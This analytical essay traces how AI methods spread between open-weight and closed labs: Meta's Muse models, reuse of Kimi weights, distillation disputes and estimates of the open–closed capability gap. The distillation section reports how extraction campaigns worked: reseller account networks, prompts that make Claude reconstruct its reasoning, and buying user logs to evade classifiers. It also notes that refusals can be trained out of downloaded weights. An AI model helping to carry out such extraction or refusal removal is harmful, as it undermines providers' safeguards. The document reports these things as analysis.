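- Money. Wagner and Griffin's sources said that Zuckerberg wanted a model Meta could sell, and that Wang favoured closed models.
- Safety. According to Telecom Live's *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy*, Wang told Bloomberg that early training had "triggered some high risk areas", mainly biological ones.
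- Timing. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg's promise that the Muse family would later include new open models.

The safety argument is consistent with the launch post, which put Muse Spark within safe margins in every category of risk that Meta measured. Meta made that judgement "given its deployment context", meaning a model on its own servers with its own filters. Kahn reports that the model refused 98% of the requests on one bioweapons benchmark. People who download a model can train the refusals away, so releasing the weights can be too risky even when the model is safe enough to sell.

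The Next Web (2026) gave a blunter explanation, that a company trying to catch up with its rivals can't let them see its architecture. Meta didn't give this reason, but it would be a good one. It contradicts Zuckerberg's 2024 claim that an open release gives away little.

### What the later open release reveals

Meta resumed releasing weights on August 10, 2026, with Muse Glimmer, a model with 30 billion weights that runs on a personal computer. In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg argued that a handful of companies should not control powerful AI. *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he presented American open models as the answer to DeepSeek and Moonshot. Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* quotes his complaint that American laboratories face more restrictions on training data than foreign ones.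 He also wanted Washington to rethink its policy on distillation.

On October 15 Meta released the weights of Muse Spark itself. CNA's *Meta releases open-weight Muse Spark model for coding, agentic tasks* gives its size as 816 billion weights, with 42 billion active at a time. Arab 48's *ميتا تتيح "ميوز سبارك" للتنزيل والتشغيل المحلي* (2026) adds that Meta built this release on Muse Spark 1.2, with extra safety training for use outside Meta's own controls. In August, Muse Spark 1.2 had been Meta's most advanced model on the market and was still closed. Outsiders can almost never check the architecture of a closed model, but they could check this one about two months later.

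| Model | Weights | Active for each token | Ordinary experts per layer | Picked for each token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 256 | 8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (April 2025) | 400 billion | 17 billion | 128 | 1 |
| Muse Spark, open version (October 2026) | 816 billion | 42 billion | 256 | 8 |

Between Maverick and Muse Spark, Meta dropped its few large experts and ended up with exactly DeepSeek's numbers. Matching settings are usually the best sign of borrowing, but these are weaker evidence because engineers like powers of two, which divide evenly among chips, and because many companies had used designs derived from V3 by 2026. Still, it is reasonable to infer that Meta got DeepSeek's approach from the paper or from people who had worked with the design elsewhere. The evidence for this is better than it was for Llama 4, the model in the news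 reports.

In *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes*, Raschka calls the small model's design "Gemma-like" and finds it closest to Gemma 3 and Gemma 4. This resemblance is not evidence for or against Bloomberg's report that Gemma was one of the models behind Avocado, because distillation passes on a model's behaviour and the student can have any architecture.

Some of the design also comes from within Meta. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes a repeating pattern of three layers that attend only to the last 2,048 tokens and use rotary embeddings, followed by one layer that attends to the whole text and has no position encoding. In Llama 4, too, only every fourth layer attended to the whole text, and those layers had no position encoding. Other parts of the design are now publicly known techniques. Glimmer shares each key-value head among 16 query heads, twice as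 many as gpt-oss does, and stores about 52 kilobytes per token in its cache, compared with 840 for Gemma 4 31B in Raschka's figures.

Meta keeps its strongest model closed. Asianet Newsable's *Meta Unveils Frontier Muse Wonder Model, Reclaiming Competitive Ground In AI Race* reports that the company sells Muse Wonder, also launched in October 2026, through a paid interface and subscriptions of up to $200 a month. Meta now gives away smaller or older models and charges for its best one, which suits a company that wants both outsiders' improvements and revenue.

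### Private models on open weights

Cursor, which makes a popular program for writing code with AI, released a model called Composer 2 in March 2026 without mentioning that it was built on another company's model. A user soon found a reference to Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the model's internal name. Cursor then confirmed that it had started from Kimi and conceded that it should have said so at the launch, so the adoption counts as disclosed.

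Cursor added that only about a quarter of the computation behind the finished model had gone into the base. If so, Cursor used about three times as much computation for further training as Moonshot had used to train the base. Cursor had an interest in stressing its own share, and outsiders can't check the figure.

Harvey, which sells AI software to law firms, did the same in August 2026 with Tenet, a model built on Kimi K3, which Moonshot had released only in July. Among the Chinese laboratories, the fastest reuse of a published architecture took two months, and that was for a small test model.

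Harvey could move faster because it started from a trained model. A laboratory that adopts Muon gets about ten lines of code and a good reason to trust them, but it still has to pay for its own pretraining run. A company that downloads K3 gets 2.8 trillion weights already trained with Moonshot's data and computation. At one byte per weight, K3 would fill the memory of 35 chips with 80 gigabytes each, but that is a small fraction of the hardware needed for pretraining. The company can also train the model further on its own specialised data and keep the result private.

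Building on open weights leaves a company dependent on others for new models. An engineer who has learned a method can use it in every later model, but Harvey can't make a successor to K3 and will need Moonshot, or someone else, to release one. The weights also come with a licence. Moonshot's licence for its K2 models requires products with more than $20 million in monthly revenue to display the Kimi name prominently, which Cursor had not done. Moonshot said afterwards that Cursor's use was authorised through a commercial partnership with the hosting company Fireworks AI.

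OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have little reason to do what Harvey did, since their own base models are at least as good as any they could download. A Chinese release is useful to them for its report. Like those labs, Meta could afford to pretrain its own model in 2025, but by Bloomberg's account it still found other companies' trained models worth learning from.

### Which research needs the weights

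Open weights also matter indirectly to closed laboratories, because outsiders can use them for research. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, examined more than 250 papers whose experiments required access to a model's weights, and sorted the uses into seven kinds. These included fine-tuning models, continuing their pretraining on new text, compressing them to run on smaller machines, combining them with one another and studying what happens inside them. Researchers cannot do most of this through a closed model's interface, though some companies sell limited fine-tuning.

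CSET picked papers that needed the weights, so its count doesn't show how much AI research overall depends on them. Researchers can test a new optimizer or a new form of attention by training small models from scratch, as Jordan did with Muon. But extending or retraining a finished model, as in YaRN, requires someone to have paid for the pretraining first.

A frontier laboratory can run all these experiments on its own models, but it benefits from open weights because they let more people try things.

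## Distillation: open-weight models that learn from closed ones

Knowledge also passes from closed laboratories to open ones. Anyone with access to a closed model can collect its answers and train another model on them. American companies and security agencies accuse most of China's leading laboratories of doing this on a large scale, in violation of the companies' terms of use. If they are right, DeepSeek and Moonshot improved their models partly by training on the answers of American models, while the companies that made those models can read DeepSeek's and Moonshot's papers for free.

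### What a student model learns

In distillation, the model that supplies the text is the teacher and the model that trains on it is the student. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, then all at Google, described the original form in 2015. It uses the teacher's probability for every possible next token, and training minimises

−Σ pᵢ·ln qᵢ

where pᵢ is the teacher's probability for token i and qᵢ is the student's. The sum is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match.

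Customers of a closed model usually see the tokens it produces but not the full set of probabilities, so they train the student to predict the teacher's text, as in pretraining. Suppose the teacher would continue a sentence with "so" 70% of the time and "but" 30% of the time. Over many samples, the two words appear in about that proportion, and the student learns similar probabilities. This takes far more text than training on the probabilities directly, because each sample supplies one word instead of the whole list. Stanford's Alpaca was an early example of the method, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*.

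Laboratories also have strong models clean up existing text, invent exercises and grade answers. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert calls all of this synthetic data and considers it arguably the most useful tool AI researchers have for improving models day to day.

A transcript of a model fixing a bug shows results of its training, such as which file it opens first and when it runs the tests. A student trained on thousands of these transcripts becomes more likely to work the same way. But the transcripts contain nothing about the teacher's optimizer, its attention design or the rewards that taught it to run the tests. The student also keeps its own architecture. Alibaba's Qwen models learned to reason at length when DeepSeek trained them on R1's output, but they didn't acquire R1's latent attention or mixture of experts.

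According to The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic considers transcripts of Claude's reasoning, or chain of thought, the best data a distiller can get. Lambert believes Google stopped showing users Gemini's full reasoning because it feared distillation. Even a complete chain of thought shows only how the model solved a problem, so a rival would still have to work out how the laboratory trained it to do so.

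### The accusations

OpenAI and Microsoft began investigating DeepSeek soon after R1's release. On February 12, 2026, OpenAI sent a memo to the House of Representatives committee on competition with China. In it, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Taipei Times (2026). OpenAI had seen accounts linked to DeepSeek employees reach its models through outside services that masked the source of the requests. The employees had also written code to collect the outputs automatically. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately answer Reuters' questions, according to The News' *OpenAI warns US lawmakers over DeepSeek AI threat*.

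Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

| Company | Exchanges | What it sought, by Anthropic's account |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe versions of sensitive answers |
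| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding as an agent, tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that ran large networks of accounts and replaced each one that Anthropic banned. One network had more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind an answer it had already finished. The result is a reconstruction, not the hidden chain of thought itself, but it can still be used as training text.

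Outsiders can't check Anthropic's logs, and Anthropic has an interest in the matter as a competitor, but its claims are specific. It says it traced some accounts to individual DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also says it detected MiniMax's distillation before MiniMax released the model it was training, and saw MiniMax move nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its launch.

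In September 2026 three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, added Alibaba, StepFun and Zhipu (under its international name, Z.AI) to the list in a joint advisory, and called distillation the core of the Chinese companies' strategy.

The advisory contains errors that weaken it. The agencies wrote that DeepSeek used GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But DeepSeek had released both by January 2025, and GPT-5 came out that August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. The agencies may have meant later updates of V3 and R1, but their dates still don't fit. They also listed gpt-oss-20b among the models Moonshot had distilled, although OpenAI's licence lets anyone train on the model's output.

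Shepard (2026) reports in *Alibaba, DeepSeek have 'systematically' siphoned AI models, says US* that a Chinese embassy spokesperson called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI industry. None of the six companies immediately responded to Bloomberg. An article from Fudan University in Shanghai describes distillation as an issue that Washington has used to align Congress and the executive branch.

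### Distillation among American laboratories

American companies also train on each other's output. Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination in his lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had trained its models on OpenAI's output. OpenAI gave this as a reason to withdraw its models from the coding program Cursor after Musk's SpaceXAI bought it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition*.

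The evidence that xAI also distilled Claude is weaker. InternetUA's *xAI Ілона Маска під підозрами у використанні даних Claude від Anthropic* (2026) summarises press reports that xAI did so for months and switched to personal accounts and middlemen after Anthropic cut off its access in January. Musk has called distillation normal for the industry.

According to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*, the American laboratory Thinking Machines pretrained its Inkling model independently, then started fine-tuning it on text from Kimi K2.5, a model made by the Chinese laboratory Moonshot. This was lawful because Kimi's weights are open, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic forbid competitors to train on their models' answers. If Anthropic is right that Moonshot distilled Claude, some of Claude's habits may have reached Inkling through Kimi.

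For the three leading closed laboratories, there is only rumour. Epoch AI mentions a suggestion that Anthropic trained on data from DeepSeek's models, but names no source. It also describes attempts to identify a model's teachers from the words it overuses, which suggest that DeepSeek switched from OpenAI's models to Gemini. Epoch AI wasn't sure how much weight to give this kind of evidence, and neither claim comes close to showing what a laboratory did. Meta's reported use of Gemma, gpt-oss and Qwen as teachers is better supported, because it is based on accounts from several insiders.

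### How much it helps

DeepSeek's own experiment with R1 and Qwen is the cleanest public test. It used about 800,000 examples, or some 4 billion tokens, and Epoch AI compared the results by size of student:

| Model | Weights active for each token | AIME (contest mathematics) | MATH (easier contest problems) | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
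| Qwen 32B | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Qwen 14B | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Qwen 7B | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 32-billion-weight student has about a twentieth of R1's 671 billion total weights but does nearly as well on mathematics. Science scores fall more than mathematics scores as the student gets smaller. The smallest model scores 33.8% on GPQA, a multiple-choice test with four options per question, which is not far above the 25% expected from guessing. A likely reason is that a small network has less room to store facts. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's "mini" models also do worse on factual questions.

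Epoch AI estimated how much pretraining compute an undistilled model would need to match the scores of distilled ones. By this estimate, distillation reduced the compute needed several-fold on GPQA and more than a hundredfold on MATH. The wide gap between the two benchmarks suggests that single benchmarks are a poor guide, so Epoch AI looked for cases where the student kept its ability across many tests. The open model Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size with a sixth of the tokens, but distillation was only one of the methods used to train it. OpenAI's mini models are probably several times smaller than their teacher models, and users preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only 56% of the time.

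Epoch AI guessed, with low confidence, that distillation reduces the computation needed several-fold, but less than tenfold. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu together, so a saving of that size would not close the gap. If distillation reduced the computation needed fourfold, a company with a tenth of a rival's chips would still need two and a half times as many chips to match the rival.

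Anthropic reported volumes large enough to matter for two of the three companies. Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens, mostly MiniMax's, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. He thought this much text could meaningfully improve a model's post-training if the company worked out how to use it, which is a research problem because a teacher's outputs sometimes make a student worse.

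He dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible. At the length he assumed, though, they would total 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens, not far short of the 4 billion used to teach Qwen to reason. The exchanges were probably shorter than he assumed, since many were requests for grades or for politically safe rewrites. He is likely right, but the number of exchanges alone isn't enough to show it.

Mahmood (2026) drew a much stronger conclusion in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, testimony to the same House committee from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank. Chinese models trail American ones by a steady few months, and he argued that copying would produce such a regular pattern, while independent work would be unlikely to. But a steady gap in computing power would also produce it, which is Epoch AI's explanation. Mahmood conceded that the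 size of the effect is hard to estimate.

### Why the student still needs reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts. GRPO limits each change using the probability that the answering model gave to every token. When Claude writes the answer, its customer doesn't have those probabilities. The student also learns nothing about its own mistakes from an answer it would never have written. In *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, Beren (2026) therefore considers other models' answers harmful during reinforcement learning. He works at Zyphra, an AI company that also distils.

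Distilled text helps most at the beginning of reinforcement learning. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time and GRPO samples a group of eight attempts. The chance that all eight fail is 0.99⁸, or 92%, and the model learns nothing from a group with no successes. If fine-tuning on a teacher's solutions raises the success rate to 20%, the chance of eight failures falls to 17%, and the model can learn from most groups instead of one in thirteen.

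A laboratory can get past this stage without a teacher. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with no worked examples. Beren adds that a company can sample many answers from its own model, keep the correct ones and fine-tune on those, though this takes extra computation. In his experience, it is harder to build varied exercises that the model can't cheat on and to check answers reliably.

Generating the attempts takes most of the computation in reinforcement learning, as Lambert points out, and no outside model can supply them. A teacher model could still grade them, and Anthropic believes DeepSeek was trying to use Claude this way. But R1-Zero's training involved about 5.3 million answers, so even if DeepSeek had used each of its 150,000 exchanges to grade one answer, Claude would have graded less than 3% of the answers in a run that size.

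In a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert argues that distillation matters less as laboratories put more effort into reinforcement learning. He thinks it is most useful when a model enters a field where American laboratories are far ahead, such as research-level physics. Given the timing, he thinks distilling from Claude Fable 5 probably had no effect on Kimi K3, but according to the security agencies' advisory, Moonshot extracted significant Fable 5 data to train it. Developers of fully open models have found that a smaller teacher often works better than the strongest one.

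### Shutting off the supply

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now share information about distillers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body they founded with Microsoft in 2023. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, a Bloomberg report from April 2026, attributes this to people familiar with the arrangement, and OpenAI confirmed its own part. The same month, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, issued a memo on foreign distillation campaigns, according to ASIS International. The security agencies later advised companies to subtly alter their models' answers when they suspect distillation, so that the data is less useful.

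Anthropic has focused its defences on Claude's reasoning. It limits how reasoning data can move between accounts, runs a classifier that blocks attempts to extract it, and charges persistent offenders for blocked requests. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports, on early evidence, that harvested data fell by around 90% to 99%. Anthropic can count only the extraction it detects, and Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) describes how distillers can get around such defences by buying logs of legitimate customers' conversations.

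If the defences hold, their effect will test the sceptics' view. The agencies' view implies that Chinese models should now fall further behind. Beren expects no great harm, because Chinese companies could pay their own experts to write solutions, as American laboratories do through data firms such as Scale and Mercor. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts a temporary setback that would hurt independent laboratories more than large technology companies with their own data.

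### Which ideas belong to the open laboratories

Distillation can explain how an open-weight model writes code or uses tools, but not latent attention, Moonshot's corrections to Muon or Kimi Delta Attention, because customers of a closed model don't see how it stores its cache or updates its weights. Epoch AI cites latent attention and GRPO as signs of DeepSeek's good research taste, though it expects laboratories with more computing power to find most of the big ideas. The dates also support DeepSeek, which published both methods by May 2024, while the earliest campaign that the security agencies allege began in late 2024.

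Closed models can also contribute to research by writing code. According to the agencies, MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, for its internal software work. A researcher who tests a new attention design with code that Claude wrote has had help from a closed laboratory, and as coding agents improve, that help could matter more than copied answers. The idea for the design would still be the researcher's, unless Claude had suggested it.

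Distillation makes benchmark scores weaker evidence that a published method works. Moonshot credits the 2.5-fold gain in efficiency from K2 to K3 to better data, Kimi Delta Attention and other changes. If Claude wrote some of that data, part of the gain came from Anthropic's model. The *Kimi Linear* experiment avoids this problem because Moonshot trained all three versions on the same text. A closed laboratory deciding whether to copy the design would learn more from that comparison than from K3's scores.

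## How long a research lead lasts

Estimates of how far the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones in 2026 range from two to ten months. They all measure the capability gap, the time between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. Much of the disagreement comes from which tests researchers choose and what they count as a match.

### Measuring the capability gap

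Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight model trailed the leading model by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. It rates models on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. For each day, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This rule is generous to open models, because one counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5% of random resamplings of the benchmark data. Requiring an outright higher score would raise the average to six months.

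The strict and generous rules can give different results for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026. It scored 151.6, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 in November 2025. Under the strict rule, K2.6 was at least five months behind at release. But the uncertainty range for its score runs from 148.4 to 159.3, so the two may count as level under the generous rule.

The average gap was 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. At that pace, the gap looks more like eight months than four. Epoch AI's earlier study found an average gap of three months for the period from January 2023 to October 2025, so the gap had widened slightly.

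*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared scores directly on a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap for K3.1 Pro had been only 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on November 4. Neither model changed in the next 29 days, but the gap grows by a day every day until someone releases a better open model. An average over several months therefore depends partly on how often open companies release models. Raschka's figures for release day avoid this problem, and they show no steady trend: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 for K3.1 Pro.

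Extrapolating from one index is risky. In June 2026 Dborin, in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended a trend line on another Artificial Analysis index and projected that the gap between open and closed models would reach zero on the same day that Raschka measured it at 93 days. Dborin's average gap over 18 benchmarks had stayed flat at just under five months.

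### SemiAnalysis's three periods

In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, written for SemiAnalysis, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue that no single set of benchmarks can cover the whole history, because companies train towards each benchmark until it stops distinguishing between models. They therefore divided the history into three periods, each with its own tests. Within each period, they scaled the scores so that the best result on each test was 100, averaged each model's scores, and measured how long open models took to match the closed model that began the period.

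| Period | Closed model to match | Open model that matched it | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | OpenAI's o1-preview | Updated DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |
| Agents | GPT-5.2 | Zhipu's GLM-5.2, June 2026 | 6 months |

The first figure is measured from March 2023, when OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3.5 Turbo. Cloutier and colleagues concluded that the catch-up time halves with each period. Three periods are little evidence of a trend, and the second halving depends on starting the third period with Opus 4.5. They chose that model because most experts regard it as the first reliable agent, but GPT-5.2 did better on their own tests. If the third period starts with GPT-5.2 instead, the catch-up time fell by less than a third.

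Estimates of the lag in the reasoning period also depend heavily on the choice of tests. Raschka counts 130 days from the release of o1-preview to that of DeepSeek-R1, since the original R1 had already caught up on his index in January 2025. On SemiAnalysis's tests, R1 was 12 points short, and DeepSeek needed another four months to close the gap. Both estimates compare the same two companies' models, but SemiAnalysis's lag is twice as long.

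### Private tests and single skills

Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions outsiders can't see, plausibly because their developers train harder towards public tests. Epoch AI warns that its figure may therefore be too low.

A 2026 comparison measured how far open models lagged behind closed ones on 17 benchmarks, eight of them private. For most benchmarks, it set thresholds five percentage points apart and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each one and the first open model doing so. The gap was eight to ten months on the private benchmarks and four to six on the public ones. On both kinds it was smallest around the release of R1 and has grown since, which contradicts the halving that SemiAnalysis found.

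The private figure could be too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and faulty hosting can lower a model's scores. Some of the older scores also came from the companies themselves. Still, two separate sets of tests showed the same pattern, so the direction of the trend is probably right.

Results for single skills vary too. Barry's study for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 matched the cyber skills the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, puts two other open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, open models were also about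 seven months behind at reasoning from photographs about how IKEA furniture is assembled.

In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) distrusts averaged indexes because a good average can hide one terrible result. He thinks the gap between open and closed models has held at about six months and expects it to stay between six and nine months. He also thinks open models will stay closest in coding, where public code and automatic checking give everyone plenty to train on.

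### Why the gap is not the lifetime of a secret

Closed laboratories can extend their lead in scores without discovering anything new if their competitors lack computing power. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* describes an example from late 2026, when the United States tightened its rules on data centres elsewhere in Asia that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Zhipu reportedly delayed its releases because it had fewer advanced chips. Tom's Hardware suggests that Chinese companies could fall about nine months behind if defences against distillation also slow them.

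Distillation has the opposite effect, because it can shrink the gap while the closed laboratory's methods stay secret.

Closed companies also wait to release models after training them. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They assume that Anthropic's Mythos model finished training in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Fable 5. Public scores don't include the lead a company has during this delay. Open companies also take time to release their models, so only the difference between the two delays would add to the measured gap.

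The company with the best model does not necessarily have the best ideas about every part of its design. DeepSeek's models trailed OpenAI's on benchmarks when it published latent attention, but other laboratories could still learn from that technique.

### Timing the ideas directly

The cases above give a more direct measure, the time between an idea's publication and its first documented use by another organisation. For each idea, the table gives this interval in months and the grade of evidence for the borrowing, with published or open-weight work listed separately from closed models. A dash means the cases contain no dated use in a closed model, though there may well have been one.

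| Idea | First made public | First documented reuse in open work | First documented use in another organisation's closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary position embeddings | April 2021 | Speech-recognition research, July 2021 (3, disclosed) | Google's PaLM, April 2022 (12, disclosed) |
| Frequency-aware scaling | Summer 2023 | Meta's Code Llama, August 2023 (under 3, inferred) | – |
| YaRN | September 2023 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 (15, disclosed) | – |
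| Many small experts with a shared one | January 2024 | Moonshot's Moonlight, February 2025 (13, disclosed) | Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, August 2026 (31, inferred) |
| GRPO | February 2024 | ByteDance's DAPO, March 2025 (13, disclosed) | Mistral's Magistral Medium, June 2025 (16, disclosed) |
| Multi-token prediction | April 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 (8, disclosed) | – |
| Latent attention | May 2024 | Moonlight, February 2025 (9, disclosed) | – |
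| Reinforcement learning on chains of thought | September 2024 (announced, method withheld) | DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 (4, inferred) | Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, December 2024 (3, inferred) |
| Muon | October 2024 | Moonlight, February 2025 (4, disclosed) | – |
| DeepSeek Sparse Attention | September 2025 | Zhipu's GLM-5, February 2026 (5, disclosed) | – |
| Kimi Delta Attention | October 2025 | AliceAI, November 2026 (13, disclosed) | – |

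The median for open work is eight months. This is an upper limit on the time to first reuse, because someone may have used an idea earlier without the cases recording it. The figure also includes the time the borrower spent on training and testing, so AliceAI's 13 months are weak evidence of how long it took to notice Kimi Delta Attention.

For most of the ideas, the inventor ended its own lead by publishing. The lead lasted from discovery to publication, and outsiders rarely know the date of discovery.

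Reinforcement learning on chains of thought is the only idea in the table whose owner tried to keep the method secret. Google offered a reasoning model three months after OpenAI announced o1, and DeepSeek published a recipe after four. If laboratories can generally rebuild a withheld method that fast, secrecy protects a lead for a few months at most. But o1's method was unusually easy to rebuild, since OpenAI had said it used reinforcement learning and DeepSeek already had the GRPO algorithm. Google may also have started its work before OpenAI's announcement, in which case it took longer than three months.

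The table leaves out methods that labs have kept secret, so it makes ideas seem to spread faster than they do. If Google used a private method for Gemini 1.5's million-token context, for example, that method isn't in the table.

The delays for the four dated uses in closed models range from three to 31 months. The 31-month figure is a poor measure of delay because it comes from Muse Spark 1.2, the first closed Meta model whose design outsiders could later inspect. Meta could already have been using small experts for a year or more when that model was released.

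### The "secret sauce" study

If laboratories kept valuable methods to themselves, their models should score better than others trained with the same amount of computation. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for this advantage in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The three MIT researchers used scores on MMLU-Pro, the hard general-knowledge test, and estimated each model's training computation from its number of weights and training tokens. They left out reasoning models. Their equation is

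ln(y/(1 − y)) = a + 0.79·log₁₀(C) + period + firm + remainder

where y is the score after a correction for guessing and C is the computation. The left-hand side is the score in log-odds, which is 0 for a score of 50% and 1.7 for about 85%. Ten times as much computation raises it by 0.79. The period term captures progress that every developer shares, the firm term captures each company's average advantage, and the remainder belongs to the individual model.

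Across all 809 models, computation accounted for 32% of the variation in scores and the residual for 47%. Shared progress and firms together accounted for the other 21% or so. Among ten major developers, computation accounted for 45%. The firm term alone explained between 14% and 34%, depending on which models the researchers included, though their introduction gives 14% to 18%.

For the best models, computation mattered far more than differences between laboratories' methods. Mertens and colleagues compared Llama 2 70B, the top scorer at the start of the period, with GPT-4.5, the top scorer at the end. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, or by 2.5 in log-odds, while computation grew about 5,000-fold. That growth alone would have added 2.9. Shared progress added 0.7, and the difference between OpenAI's methods and Meta's added 0.3. GPT-4.5 was less efficient than OpenAI's other models, which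 subtracted 1.3. These figures are rounded. By the same equation, 0.3 is equivalent to about 2.4 times as much computation, which is useful but far less than the 5,000-fold growth.

This supports the view that the capability gap is mainly a gap in computing power. It is also consistent with open companies staying so close to laboratories with vastly more resources, which puzzles Lambert. Scores rise only with the logarithm of computation, so a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips scores 0.79 lower whether the leader spends millions or billions.

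The estimates for single firms need more caution than the paper's title suggests. Compared with small developers, Microsoft got 60 times as much out of its computation and DeepSeek only 2.3 times. That was the smallest advantage of the ten major developers, although other companies have copied DeepSeek's methods more visibly than anyone else's. Methods that everyone adopts count as shared progress rather than as DeepSeek's advantage, and its average includes older models. The estimated advantages for OpenAI and Anthropic are roughly tenfold and ninefold, but the error bars are wide enough to include no advantage. The researchers had to rely on outside estimates of how much computation the leading closed models used.

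Some of the "sauce" is computation that the study doesn't count. Among major developers, the computation needed for a score of 15% fell 50-fold. The most efficient model was Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by cutting down a larger model and training the result on the larger model's outputs. The study's figure for Minitron covers about 100 billion training tokens and leaves out the training of the larger model.

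Efficiency varied greatly among models from the same firm. After the researchers controlled for firm, date and amount of computation, a model at the 90th percentile still used its computation 41 times as efficiently as one at the 10th. On a mathematics benchmark the ratio was 186. The researchers suggest that experiments, specialised models and the unpredictability of training may explain this. Errors in the computation estimates would also widen the range. But if even part of the range is real, companies can't reliably repeat their own best results, and a rival who obtained one firm's recipe might not get that firm's best model.

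The study can't show how long a firm's advantage lasts, because it treats each firm's advantage as constant over the two and a half years. If a laboratory had a method to itself for six months, the benefit would mostly be counted in the remainder for its models from those months. Shared progress was also uneven. Compared with the first third of the period, developers needed 7.8 times less computation for a given score in the middle third and 7.5 times less in the last. Perhaps laboratories had moved their best efforts to reasoning by then. Mertens and colleagues still take the differences between firms as a sign that technology spreads more slowly than people often assume.

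### How fast industrial secrets leaked

In 1985 the economist Edwin Mansfield published a survey of 100 American manufacturers on how quickly rivals learn about a firm's research and development. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a product or process within 12 to 18 months, and about the detailed workings of a new product or process within about a year. Learning about the decision probably takes longer because there is no product to examine yet.

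A year is longer than the three or four months it took to follow o1 and the eight-month median in the table. The real difference may be larger, because Mansfield measured when rivals had the information, while the table shows when they had trained a model with it. But most of the ideas in the table were published deliberately, whereas the firms Mansfield studied were mostly trying to keep theirs secret.

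According to Lambert, people in Silicon Valley accept that researchers chat with friends at other companies about the latest technical secrets of their models.

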